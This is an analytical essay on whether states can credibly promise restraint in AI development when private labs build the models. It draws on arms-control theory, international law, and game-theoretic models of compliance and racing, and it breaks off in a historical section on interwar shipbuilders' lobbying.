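# Arms control when the developers are private companies: states, AI labs and the stability of treaties

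## Why a treaty between states depends on private companies

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or other dangerous capabilities. Governments negotiate and sign the agreements and answer to each other for keeping them, but private companies often make what the agreements limit. This is especially true of artificial intelligence. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable AI models, so a government that promised a rival to slow AI development would mostly be making a promise about what those companies would do.

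Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe the leading AI laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. These companies have their own investors, customers and convictions, and they do not sign treaties. Arms control theory, which developed around governments and their armies, only partly explains whether a state can credibly promise restraint on these companies' behalf.

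### What counts as arms control

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The relationship between military rivals, they wrote, is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, making the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and limiting the violence if war comes. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) reprints the passage alongside some definitions from the same years that fell out of use. One of them, by Donald Brennan, is still a good test: a control measure should remove more danger than it adds.

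Arms control does not require anyone to disarm. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from 1961, even leaves open whether the level of armament falls. A pause in training AI models, a cap on computing power or a shared rule about releasing dangerous models could each count as arms control if rivals adopted it to reduce a shared danger. AI's civilian uses make such agreements harder to draw up. As Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception*, almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and states that want to curb military competition do not want to lose the civilian benefits.

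### Why rivals doubt each other's promises

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war, but at least one would have a reason to break it. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other safely in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot the other in the back.

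Suppose that states A and B divide something worth 1, and that A gets a share x in peacetime. If A attacks first, it wins with probability p₁. If B attacks first, A wins with the lower probability p₂. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b. A keeps the peace only if x > p₁ − a, and B keeps it only if x < p₂ + b. Both conditions can hold only if the advantage of striking first, p₁ − p₂, is smaller than the combined losses from fighting, a + b. For example, suppose A wins 70 per cent of the time when it strikes first and 30 per cent when B does, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A then needs a share above 0.6, but B keeps the peace only if A's share is below 0.4. No split satisfies both states, even though an outside enforcer could make both better off.

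Rivals who expect to deal with each other for years can sometimes cooperate without an outside enforcer, since cheating would spoil future cooperation. Fearon points out that this does not help gunslingers, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate later. How closely AI resembles their situation depends on how decisive a technical lead would be, which nobody knows yet. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries believe the state will uphold. They worry that a country with overwhelming AI capabilities might gain so much by breaking its word that the damage to its reputation would hardly matter, though they stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible.

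The obvious remedy is inspection, because if each side could watch the other closely enough, cheating would bring a quick response and trust would hardly matter. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom choose this remedy when they spend about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their militaries. They argue that inspectors see too much. Someone who comes to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how best to attack it. The inspected state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying and still be safe afterwards, and sometimes no level of openness achieves both.

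Coe and Vaynman put this into a model in which state B may secretly arm while state A watches. They begin with a deal that admits no inspectors, so that A relies on its own spies and satellites. Arming costs B an amount k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If an attempt has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. The deal creates a surplus S, the value that the two sides save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, and A can use that surplus to reward B for complying. A workable deal exists only if

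δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

where δ discounts the future, W is what B could expect from a conflict once armed, and V is what B would get if the deal collapsed. On the left is the reward that B would lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out (a successful attempt gives itself away). On the right is B's temptation to cheat. Admitting inspectors raises τ, which makes the condition easier to meet. But inspection can also improve A's prospects in a war, and if it improves them enough, A becomes the one with a reason to break the deal.

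The historical evidence comes from three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of all arming worldwide in the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq, which had no hidden weapons programme to protect, blocked the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure of Germany's compliance. The great powers did limit their largest warships, because they could check compliance by espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own.

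Coe and Vaynman also claim that domestic politics troubles arms control only because this trade-off is usually so severe that each state refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other state's hawks. This explanation seems incomplete for AI. In their model, state B decides for itself whether to arm and whether to admit inspectors. A government whose private companies develop AI does not fully control either decision, and it cannot show foreign inspectors a training run that it has not discovered itself. Inspections could also expose secrets that belong to the company, which may worry more about a competitor learning them than about an air strike.

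Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same tradition to a pause in AI development. Two governments can sustain the pause when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. This gets harder over time because chips and data centres keep accumulating while AI models do not advance. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later, so detection and response have to get faster. Gan models only the two governments and leaves the race among each country's own laboratories to companion papers.

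### The negotiator's second table

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) introduced the "two-level game", now the standard way to think about the people behind a negotiator. A national leader sits at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, government agencies, interest groups and political advisers at home. A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other. Robert Strauss, who represented the United States in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, recalled spending as much time negotiating with American industry, labour and members of Congress as with foreign governments.

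A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of all agreements that would win approval at home. He calls this approval ratification, and he uses the word for any decision, formal or informal, that a country must make to endorse or carry out a deal. In one of his examples, a debtor government accepts an austerity programme from the International Monetary Fund, but the country's labour unions withhold their cooperation. Ratification has then failed, regardless of what parliament did. AI companies that refused to slow down would be in the same position as those unions.

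Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so small win-sets make failure more likely. A small win-set can also help a negotiator bargain, because he can say that he would gladly accept a proposal but could never get it approved at home. American officials did this when they warned Panama that a treaty on its canal would have to satisfy sixty-seven senators. A government could cite opposition from its AI companies in the same way, sincerely or not.

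Putnam distinguishes two ways a government can break a promise. In voluntary defection, a government that could keep its word decides not to. In involuntary defection, a government cannot deliver what it promised because it failed to secure ratification at home. The Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato, for example, promised President Nixon a concession on textiles and could not deliver it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Fear of either kind of defection can prevent an agreement. Outsiders may also struggle to tell the two apart, and a government that cheats on purpose has good reason to claim that it had no choice.

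Domestic politics can also save a deal. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that in each of the main governments a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that foreign pressure helped this minority to prevail. The other leaders worried throughout about whether Carter could deliver on energy, but the governments fulfilled virtually every pledge. Leadership transitions and social unrest also sometimes enable arms control, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's recent book. An AI laboratory that would like to slow down, but cannot risk doing so alone, might play the same role as the minorities did at Bonn.

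### The other side's companies

Companies would have to approve an AI agreement and then carry it out month after month, so it would depend on parties the foreign government may never meet. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the training of new models. Washington would have to get American developers to cooperate and judge whether Beijing could make Chinese developers comply. Beijing would face the same two problems, with the roles reversed.

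Neither government has much direct authority over the other's companies. Each can only judge how well the other government controls them. That depends on whether the other government would detect a breach, impose a penalty larger than the company's gain, stop the company from profiting by moving abroad, and consider enforcement worth the political damage. Firm defection occurs when a company does what the agreement forbids, either in secret or through a loophole. It can make a government that meant to comply an involuntary defector.

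A rival state may not distinguish between a company's actions and its government's. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way and discovers a forbidden training run will probably conclude that the government ordered it, and respond accordingly.

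### What international law asks of a state

International law starts from the assumption that a company and its state are separate. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission notes that the law could in theory attribute to a state everything its citizens and companies do, but does not, partly out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A state answers for its own organs and for those who act under their direction, instigation or control, but not for private conduct as such.

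The legal standard for "control" is high. When Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contra rebels, the International Court of Justice held that heavy subsidies did not make everything the rebels did an American act. The United States would have needed effective control of the specific operations. By this standard, a defence contract would probably not make an AI company's training run an act of the state.

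A government can still be at fault for what it failed to do. In 1923 assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out Greece's border with Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and bring the criminals to justice. Lawyers call this obligation due diligence, and a state can meet it even if the harm happens anyway.

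In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied due diligence to greenhouse gas emissions. It said that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system. It added that a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit private actors' emissions (reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, 2025). The opinion concerns the climate, so courts would have to extend its reasoning to find a similar duty for AI, but an AI treaty could include that duty explicitly.

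A treaty could also make states responsible for what their companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did. In the 1950s and 1960s the Soviet Union wanted no private companies in space, while the United States wanted to allow them. Article VI was the compromise, which *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) sums up as "private activity but public responsibility". States bear international responsibility for their "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private entity carries them out, and they must authorise and continuously supervise private activities. This goes further than the general rules, under which a government that took proper care has a defence when a company misbehaves, because Article VI does not distinguish between what a state does in space and what its companies do.

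The duty to supervise private companies under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is the closest existing law comes to a state promising restraint on its companies' behalf, but it has two weaknesses as a model for AI. The first is that supervision was easy to promise in 1967, when only a handful of states could reach space and there was almost nobody to supervise. AI companies, by contrast, already exist before any such treaty.

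The other weakness is that the treaty never defines "national activities". Some experts read the phrase as the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. Others tie it to the state that launched the spacecraft, which causes trouble when a company buys a satellite already in orbit, since the buyer's state had no part in the launch. A third group holds states responsible for whatever falls under their jurisdiction, by territory or nationality. Von der Dunk finds support for this reading in later space agreements, but it may make several states responsible for the same activity. An AI company could have its legal seat in one country, its data centres in another and its researchers in a third, so an AI treaty would have to settle which government is responsible for the company before it had a reason to move.

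Legal responsibility for a treaty does not give a government the power to carry it out. The International Law Commission holds that a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of its international obligations. If a treaty binds the United States and Congress or a court stops the president from enforcing it, the country is still in breach. It may then have to end the breach, guarantee that it will not happen again, or pay compensation. These remedies come only after the breach, whereas a rival that fears a permanent disadvantage wants to prevent it.

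### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field. All three are American, as are xAI and Meta. The main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some months behind.

The owners of AI companies want different things. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company that, like Meta, earns most of its money from advertising. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Since a restructuring in 2025, a non-profit foundation has controlled the business, in which Microsoft holds a large stake. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Alibaba has a large online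 retail business.

The companies' beliefs do not always match their financial interests. Patell and Guest note that several American developers openly say they aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Anthropic's leaders also warn that such systems could be extremely dangerous, and argue that cautious developers should lead their development if the technology is coming anyway. A company that reasons this way may well support a rule that binds all its competitors but refuse to stop alone.

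The government is a customer of these firms, but they depend little on its business. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Patell and Guest expect that the state could buy strategically important capabilities from companies that stay independent, though they allow that the two may grow closer. For now, a defence ministry has far less leverage over Google than over a shipyard that builds only warships. A halt in training would also hurt some laboratories more than others. Alphabet could fall back on its advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models and have raised money on the expectation of better ones.

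## A model of two states and their AI companies

Suppose two rival states sign a treaty limiting the training of new AI models. Each has several frontier developers on its territory and passes a law that binds them to the treaty's limits. The companies then decide whether to obey, their government decides whether to punish those that do not, and the rival government decides how to respond to any breach it discovers. A simple model can show when the treaty will survive these decisions. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

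### What a company weighs

Let a company's payoff from complying be 0, so that every other payoff measures how much better or worse off the company would be than if it complied. Compliance may still be expensive, even though its payoff is set at 0.

One alternative is to cheat at home, for instance by training a forbidden model in a data centre that is supposed to be serving customers. Cheating brings a gain g. With probability p the government detects the breach and acts on it, and the company then pays a penalty F. On average, cheating is worth g − pF. The other alternative is to move abroad, out of the law's reach, for a payoff m. This is whatever the company would gain by going, minus everything it would lose. The company chooses the largest of 0, g − pF and m, so it complies only if

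pF ≥ g and m ≤ 0

If a forbidden training run would bring a company $10 billion, and the government has a 25 per cent chance of catching and punishing it, the penalty must be at least $40 billion to deter it. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the penalty must be at least $200 billion, which may be more than the company is worth. A government cannot take more from a company than the company has, so it cannot make up for poor detection by threatening larger fines.

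Exclusion from future deals can also serve as a penalty. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, imagines a voluntary body that helps laboratories share computing power and data. It charges a fee on every deal, spends the money on safety research, and excludes any laboratory it catches bypassing it. A laboratory gains by bypassing the body only if the fee it saves is worth more than all the future deals it loses. There are few frontier developers, so each could expect many such deals and would lose a lot if excluded. But a company that expected one forbidden model to put it permanently ahead would have little reason to care about future deals with its competitors.

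### Why fines do not stop a company from leaving

The penalty F does not appear in m, because a company that has moved out of reach no longer has to pay it. Suppose the penalty is $60 billion and the chance of punishment is 25 per cent. Cheating for a gain of $10 billion then has an expected value of −$5 billion, so the company will not cheat. But if moving abroad would make it $2 billion better off, it will move. Doubling the penalty would make cheating even less attractive but would not change the $2 billion gain from moving.

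Tougher enforcement can cause a company to move. With a penalty of $20 billion, the same company would expect to gain $5 billion by cheating, so it would stay and cheat. Raising the penalty to $60 billion would make it leave. That could be worse for the treaty, since inspectors can still reach a company that cheats at home.

What keeps a company in the country is whatever it would have to leave behind:

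- **Chips.** A data centre takes years to replace, and a government can refuse to let the chips inside it leave the country.
- **Staff.** Some researchers will not emigrate, though those who do take their knowledge with them.
- **Licences.** A company may lose permission to use technology or to operate in regulated industries.
- **Markets.** A government can ban the sale of models that a company trained abroad in breach of the treaty's limits.

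Suppose freedom from the treaty is worth $12 billion to a company, but by moving it would lose chips worth $5 billion, staff worth $3 billion and sales worth $6 billion. Then m, its net gain from moving, is −$2 billion, and the company stays. If a third country offers to replace the chips for free, m rises to $3 billion and the company moves. A treaty between two states therefore depends partly on what other states are willing to offer. It also depends on whether a company can move only its training runs and keep selling at home, in which case it gives up very little.

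*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that national AI regulation will fail because companies can exploit differences between countries' rules, much as globalisation has undermined labour standards. That conclusion seems too general, because few places could host a frontier developer's data centres, whereas a clothing manufacturer can find sewing machines in many countries. More worryingly, the paper also argues that work that needs the most advanced data centres today will later run on ordinary equipment, so chips will gradually do less to tie a company to its home country.

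### What the government weighs

The chance of punishment, p, depends on the government's willingness to act as well as its ability to detect breaches. Let V be the treaty's value to the government, which it would lose if it let a breach pass and the treaty collapsed. Let L be the political damage that lobbying would do to a government that enforces the rules, such as lost campaign money, threatened job cuts, or accusations of handing victory to a foreign rival. The government enforces the rules only if V > L. Otherwise p is zero, even if the law prescribes penalties, and every company that would gain from cheating will cheat.

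Companies can deliberately raise L by lobbying. A company that complies because it expects punishment would gain g if the government didn't enforce the rules, so it would be willing to spend up to g on lobbying against enforcement. Six companies that each stood to gain $10 billion could together justify spending up to $60 billion. This lobbying is part of the domestic bargaining at Putnam's second table, and g gives a dollar limit on what each company would spend on it. Companies that want the rules enforced can lobby to lower L.

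*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) suggests that constraining AI can be politically difficult even without much lobbying. When politicians think of AI as a race their country has to win, they say they support responsible AI but put off rules that would constrain the technology. One of its examples is the G7's Hiroshima Process, which made reports on the risks of advanced AI voluntary so that no country would make itself less competitive.

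The treaty's value depends on how dangerous the government thinks the race is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and allow the harm from a catastrophe to be greater than that. If both states consider catastrophe bad enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they do not, they race, knowing it may end in catastrophe. Between these extremes, there are cases where each would pause if it could trust the other to, and cases where the leader pauses but the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control. But they treat each state as a single player, and a government's growing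 fear does not necessarily change what its companies want.

How much a treaty would improve safety is also uncertain. In Gan's simulation of a pause, two countries that race face an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, which falls to 7 per cent if they first pause together for 24 months and do safety research. This assumes that the danger ends once the first country finishes developing its AI. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 79 per cent.

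### The four conditions

Putting the companies and the government together, a state can credibly promise restraint on its companies' behalf if four conditions hold:

1. **Visible breaches.** The government detects breaches often enough for a penalty that it could really impose to deter them.
2. **Penalties above gains.** The expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from cheating, so pF ≥ g.
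3. **No profit in leaving.** Moving abroad would not make the company better off, so m ≤ 0.
4. **Enforcement worth its political cost.** The treaty is worth more to the government than the political cost of punishing a company, so V > L.

Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. Perfect detection is useless if the government will not act on what it finds, and a government determined to act can do little to a company that has already left. The conditions also affect each other. A company that could profitably leave can threaten to do so, which makes enforcement politically harder. A government that is reluctant to punish violations may also choose to put little effort into detecting them.

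All four conditions have to hold in both countries, and each government has to believe that they hold in the other.

### How unruly companies give a cheating state cover

Even if the conditions mostly hold, some company may miscalculate or take a risk. Suppose an honest government has six companies that decide independently, and each complies with probability 0.95. The chance that none of them breaks the treaty is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. If each complies with probability 0.99, that chance is 0.94. With six companies in each of the two countries, the chance that no company breaks the treaty is 0.54 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

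Now suppose that the rival discovers a breach and has to work out who is responsible. Beforehand, it thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the government was secretly cheating, in which case a breach was certain. If b is the probability that an honest government's companies would produce a breach anyway, Bayes' rule gives

P(state is cheating, given a breach) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × b)

When each company complies with probability 0.95, b is about 0.26, and a breach raises the rival's suspicion from 20 to 49 per cent. When each complies with probability 0.99, b is about 0.06, and suspicion rises to 81 per cent. A breach is therefore much weaker evidence against a government whose companies often misbehave, and a government that wants to cheat can blame such companies for the breach.

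Suppose a rival will abandon the treaty if it thinks the other government is probably cheating. It would stay after a breach by one of the unruly companies, when the probability of cheating is 49 per cent, but leave after a breach by one of the well-behaved ones, when it is 81 per cent. In 19 per cent of the cases where it leaves, the government was honest. Better control of companies therefore makes breaches rarer, but makes each one more likely to make the rival leave.

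The rival can learn more by watching what the accused government does next. Suppose that an honest government would punish the company 90 per cent of the time and a cheating one only 30 per cent of the time, because a real punishment would destroy the advantage the cheating government wanted. Starting from 49 per cent, the rival's suspicion then falls to 24 per cent if it sees a punishment and rises to 87 per cent if it sees none. The fourth condition therefore matters for more than deterrence, since a government that would harm itself too much by punishing its companies looks guilty even when it is not.

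These calculations assume that the companies' decisions are independent, which is unlikely. They face the same law and inspectors, and they compete with each other. If lobbying pushed L above V, the chance of punishment would fall to zero for all of them at once. In the extreme case they all comply or all cheat together:

| Each company complies with probability | Companies decide | Chance of no breach | Suspicion after a breach |
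|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | independently | 0.74 | 49% |
| 0.95 | all together | 0.95 | 83% |
| 0.99 | independently | 0.94 | 81% |
| 0.99 | all together | 0.99 | 96% |

If each company's chance of complying stays the same, correlation between the companies' decisions makes breaches less frequent but much larger. It also changes how a rival should interpret a large breach. Six companies cheating at once would almost prove a government plan if they decided independently, because it would be so unlikely by chance, but if their decisions are correlated, it may only mean that they all noticed the same weakness in enforcement.

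Cheating can also spread, because a company that suspects a competitor of cheating has more to gain by cheating too. The chance of a first breach may then still be about a quarter, as in the independent case, but one breach is likely to lead to several.

A cheating state may also hide a breach better than a company can. If the rival is half as likely to notice a breach that the government organised as one that a company committed alone, discovering a breach raises the rival's suspicion that the state is cheating to only 32 per cent in the 0.95 case.

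### Where the gain from cheating comes from

The gain g depends on what a company expects to win by getting ahead, and on how much of the added danger it would bear itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) gives an early model of this, in which n teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

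If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. More companies therefore usually make a treaty more necessary, and harder to keep because more of them might break it. But Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

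Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the temptation. Several laboratories choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The period at stake begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least

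Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three laboratories, Gan uses r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives about 8.3 per cent. If one rule bound all three, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent. They would bear the whole hazard between them, and moving together would not change who won.

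With these values the racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent assumption from a published scenario. If it is 25 per cent instead, the racing laboratories' threshold drops from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent, so the temptation is smaller but remains.

Voluntary restraint achieves little in this model. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce the share of compute they use for capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. This brings 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound everyone. A pledge by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan finds one way to remove this temptation without a rule. If every laboratory immediately published everything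 it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead. However, foreign rivals could also read the results, which is a serious drawback for a treaty between rivals.

Companies might also restrain themselves if a disaster would cost them enough. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that continually choose how fast to develop their technology, while safety improves independently at a steady rate. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits is possible only when capability exceeds what safety can handle. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader eventually pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels both outcomes are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

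Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when they race, and safety improves at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety would reduce each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points. If the firms started level with each other and with safety, both would be better off slowing down if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year. Under those conditions, a treaty might need only modest penalties. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to society.

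However, more danger does not always make firms more cautious. In a variant of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the risk continues after firms stop advancing. If the technology is already very dangerous, the firms have little future to protect, so a uniformly higher risk makes them race for longer. They hold back because of how much more dangerous the next step would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also remain at risk when they pause, but safety eventually catches up. A pause therefore seems much more attractive to companies if it gives safety research time to work.

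### Does openness help?

The first of the four conditions requires a government to see what its companies are doing, and a treaty may require it to show a rival as well. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines the effects of such openness by extending the work of Armstrong and colleagues to two states in a race where the more capable one does not always win. In its model, races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less when they are far apart but sacrifice safety when they find that they are close. On balance, openness reduces the risk except when the race is highly decisive.

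Both effects have historical parallels. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles and rushed to build more. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, openness led the United States to speed up. It had not made its satellite programme urgent until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and it launched its own satellite four months later.

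Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable conclusion about openness. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for some time before deploying them, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two models probably disagree because they treat time differently. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and adjust. A treaty in force is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the treaty collapsed, however, each side would know from inspections exactly how close its rival was, which could make the race that followed more reckless.

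### How long two governments could sustain a pause

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause in AI development between two governments. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps pausing, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If monitoring exposes the advance in time for the other country to resume development, both get 1.0.

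A chance of exposure of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating here. A cheat gets 1.0 if exposed and 3.2 otherwise, which at that chance averages 2.5, the same as complying. But the exposure has to come within the response window, the time that a secret programme would need to catch up with the paused leader. If the window is w months long, deterrence requires monitoring that would produce at least 0.383/w findings a month, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0).

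Monitoring also costs money. A country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing and will not spend more than that on checking. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 for each monthly finding, it will pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 6.89 months. The window starts at 12 months and shrinks below that length in month 18.9 of the pause, when cooperation is no longer supportable.

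Changing the terms moves this date:

| Terms of the pause | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| One month's delay before a country can respond | 14.8 |
| Two months' delay | 10.9 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | never |
| Follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader | never |

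Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. Cooperation becomes more valuable, and a window of 5.44 months is enough for the countries. The figure for half-price monitoring is the end of the range the model covers. The assumed pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a secret programme would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these results are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more informative than the dates, and it suggests that a long pause, such as the five years proposed in Plan A, would need cheap monitoring and a fast response. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a related test, in which the most stable agreement is the one where defecting first least improves a country's chance of winning the race. Prompt detection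 helps because the other country can then immediately abandon the agreement too.

### What is lost by treating each country as one actor

If all four conditions held in both countries, the companies would do what their governments had promised, and modeling each country as a single actor would do little harm. Gan's agreement model leaves the companies out, and several of its results change once companies can act on their own.

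In Gan's game, every secret advance is a government's decision, so it makes sense for the other government to respond by racing. With private companies, the same response could end a treaty that both governments wanted to keep. Suppose that each country has six companies, that each company complies with probability 0.95 in any given year, and that any breach ends the treaty. The treaty then has only a 38 per cent chance of lasting to month 18.9. If each company complies with probability 0.99, the chance is 83 per cent. The rival could investigate before responding, but working out whether a company acted alone takes time. In the table above, a delay of two months ends the treaty eight months earlier.

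A threat that deters a government also may not deter its companies. Losing the benefits of the treaty can be enough to deter a government from cheating, but the company responsible bears only part of that loss. If the company expects to gain $10 billion from a forbidden model and lose $5 billion from the treaty's collapse, it will build the model even if the rival is certain to detect it. To deter the company, its own government has to add a penalty of more than $5 billion.

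Companies eager to resume development could strengthen an agreement in one way, by making their country's threat to resume very convincing. That threat deters a rival only if the rival believes it.

Even a small political penalty for enforcing the agreement can make it much harder to sustain. Suppose that restraining its own companies lowers each government's payoff by 0.2 in the units of Gan's model, so that mutual restraint is worth 2.3 instead of 2.5. A government that secretly cheats avoids this penalty, because its companies are happy to help. Putting the lower value into Gan's formulas raises the minimum response window from 6.89 to 10.9 months. Cooperation then becomes unsustainable in the fourth month of the pause instead of the nineteenth. If the penalty is 0.5, the minimum window is about 21 months, but only 12 months are available on the first day, so the governments cannot sustain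 the pause at all.

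## Arms makers between the world wars: lobbying at Geneva and production abroad

In the 1920s, governments tried to limit weapons that private companies built, and some of those companies resisted. American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist who worked against a proposed naval treaty. German companies, bound by the Treaty of Versailles, moved forbidden work to countries where the treaty's inspectors could not go.

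### The shipbuilders' man at Geneva

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers, but not the number of cruisers, the smaller and faster warships that protected trade routes. In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva to extend the limits to all warships. France and Italy declined, so only the United States, Britain and Japan took part in the conference, which ran from 20 June to 4 August.

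According to the Senate Munitions Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), the US Navy had given Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News Shipbuilding and New York Shipbuilding $53,744,000 of work a few months earlier, and a treaty put that work at risk. Fanning's *Peace And Disarmament* (1994) recounts that on 17 March 1927 the companies' executives hired William Shearer, whose fee for Geneva was $25,000. Shearer campaigned for a bigger navy and had written a novel about a Japanese plot to crush the United States.

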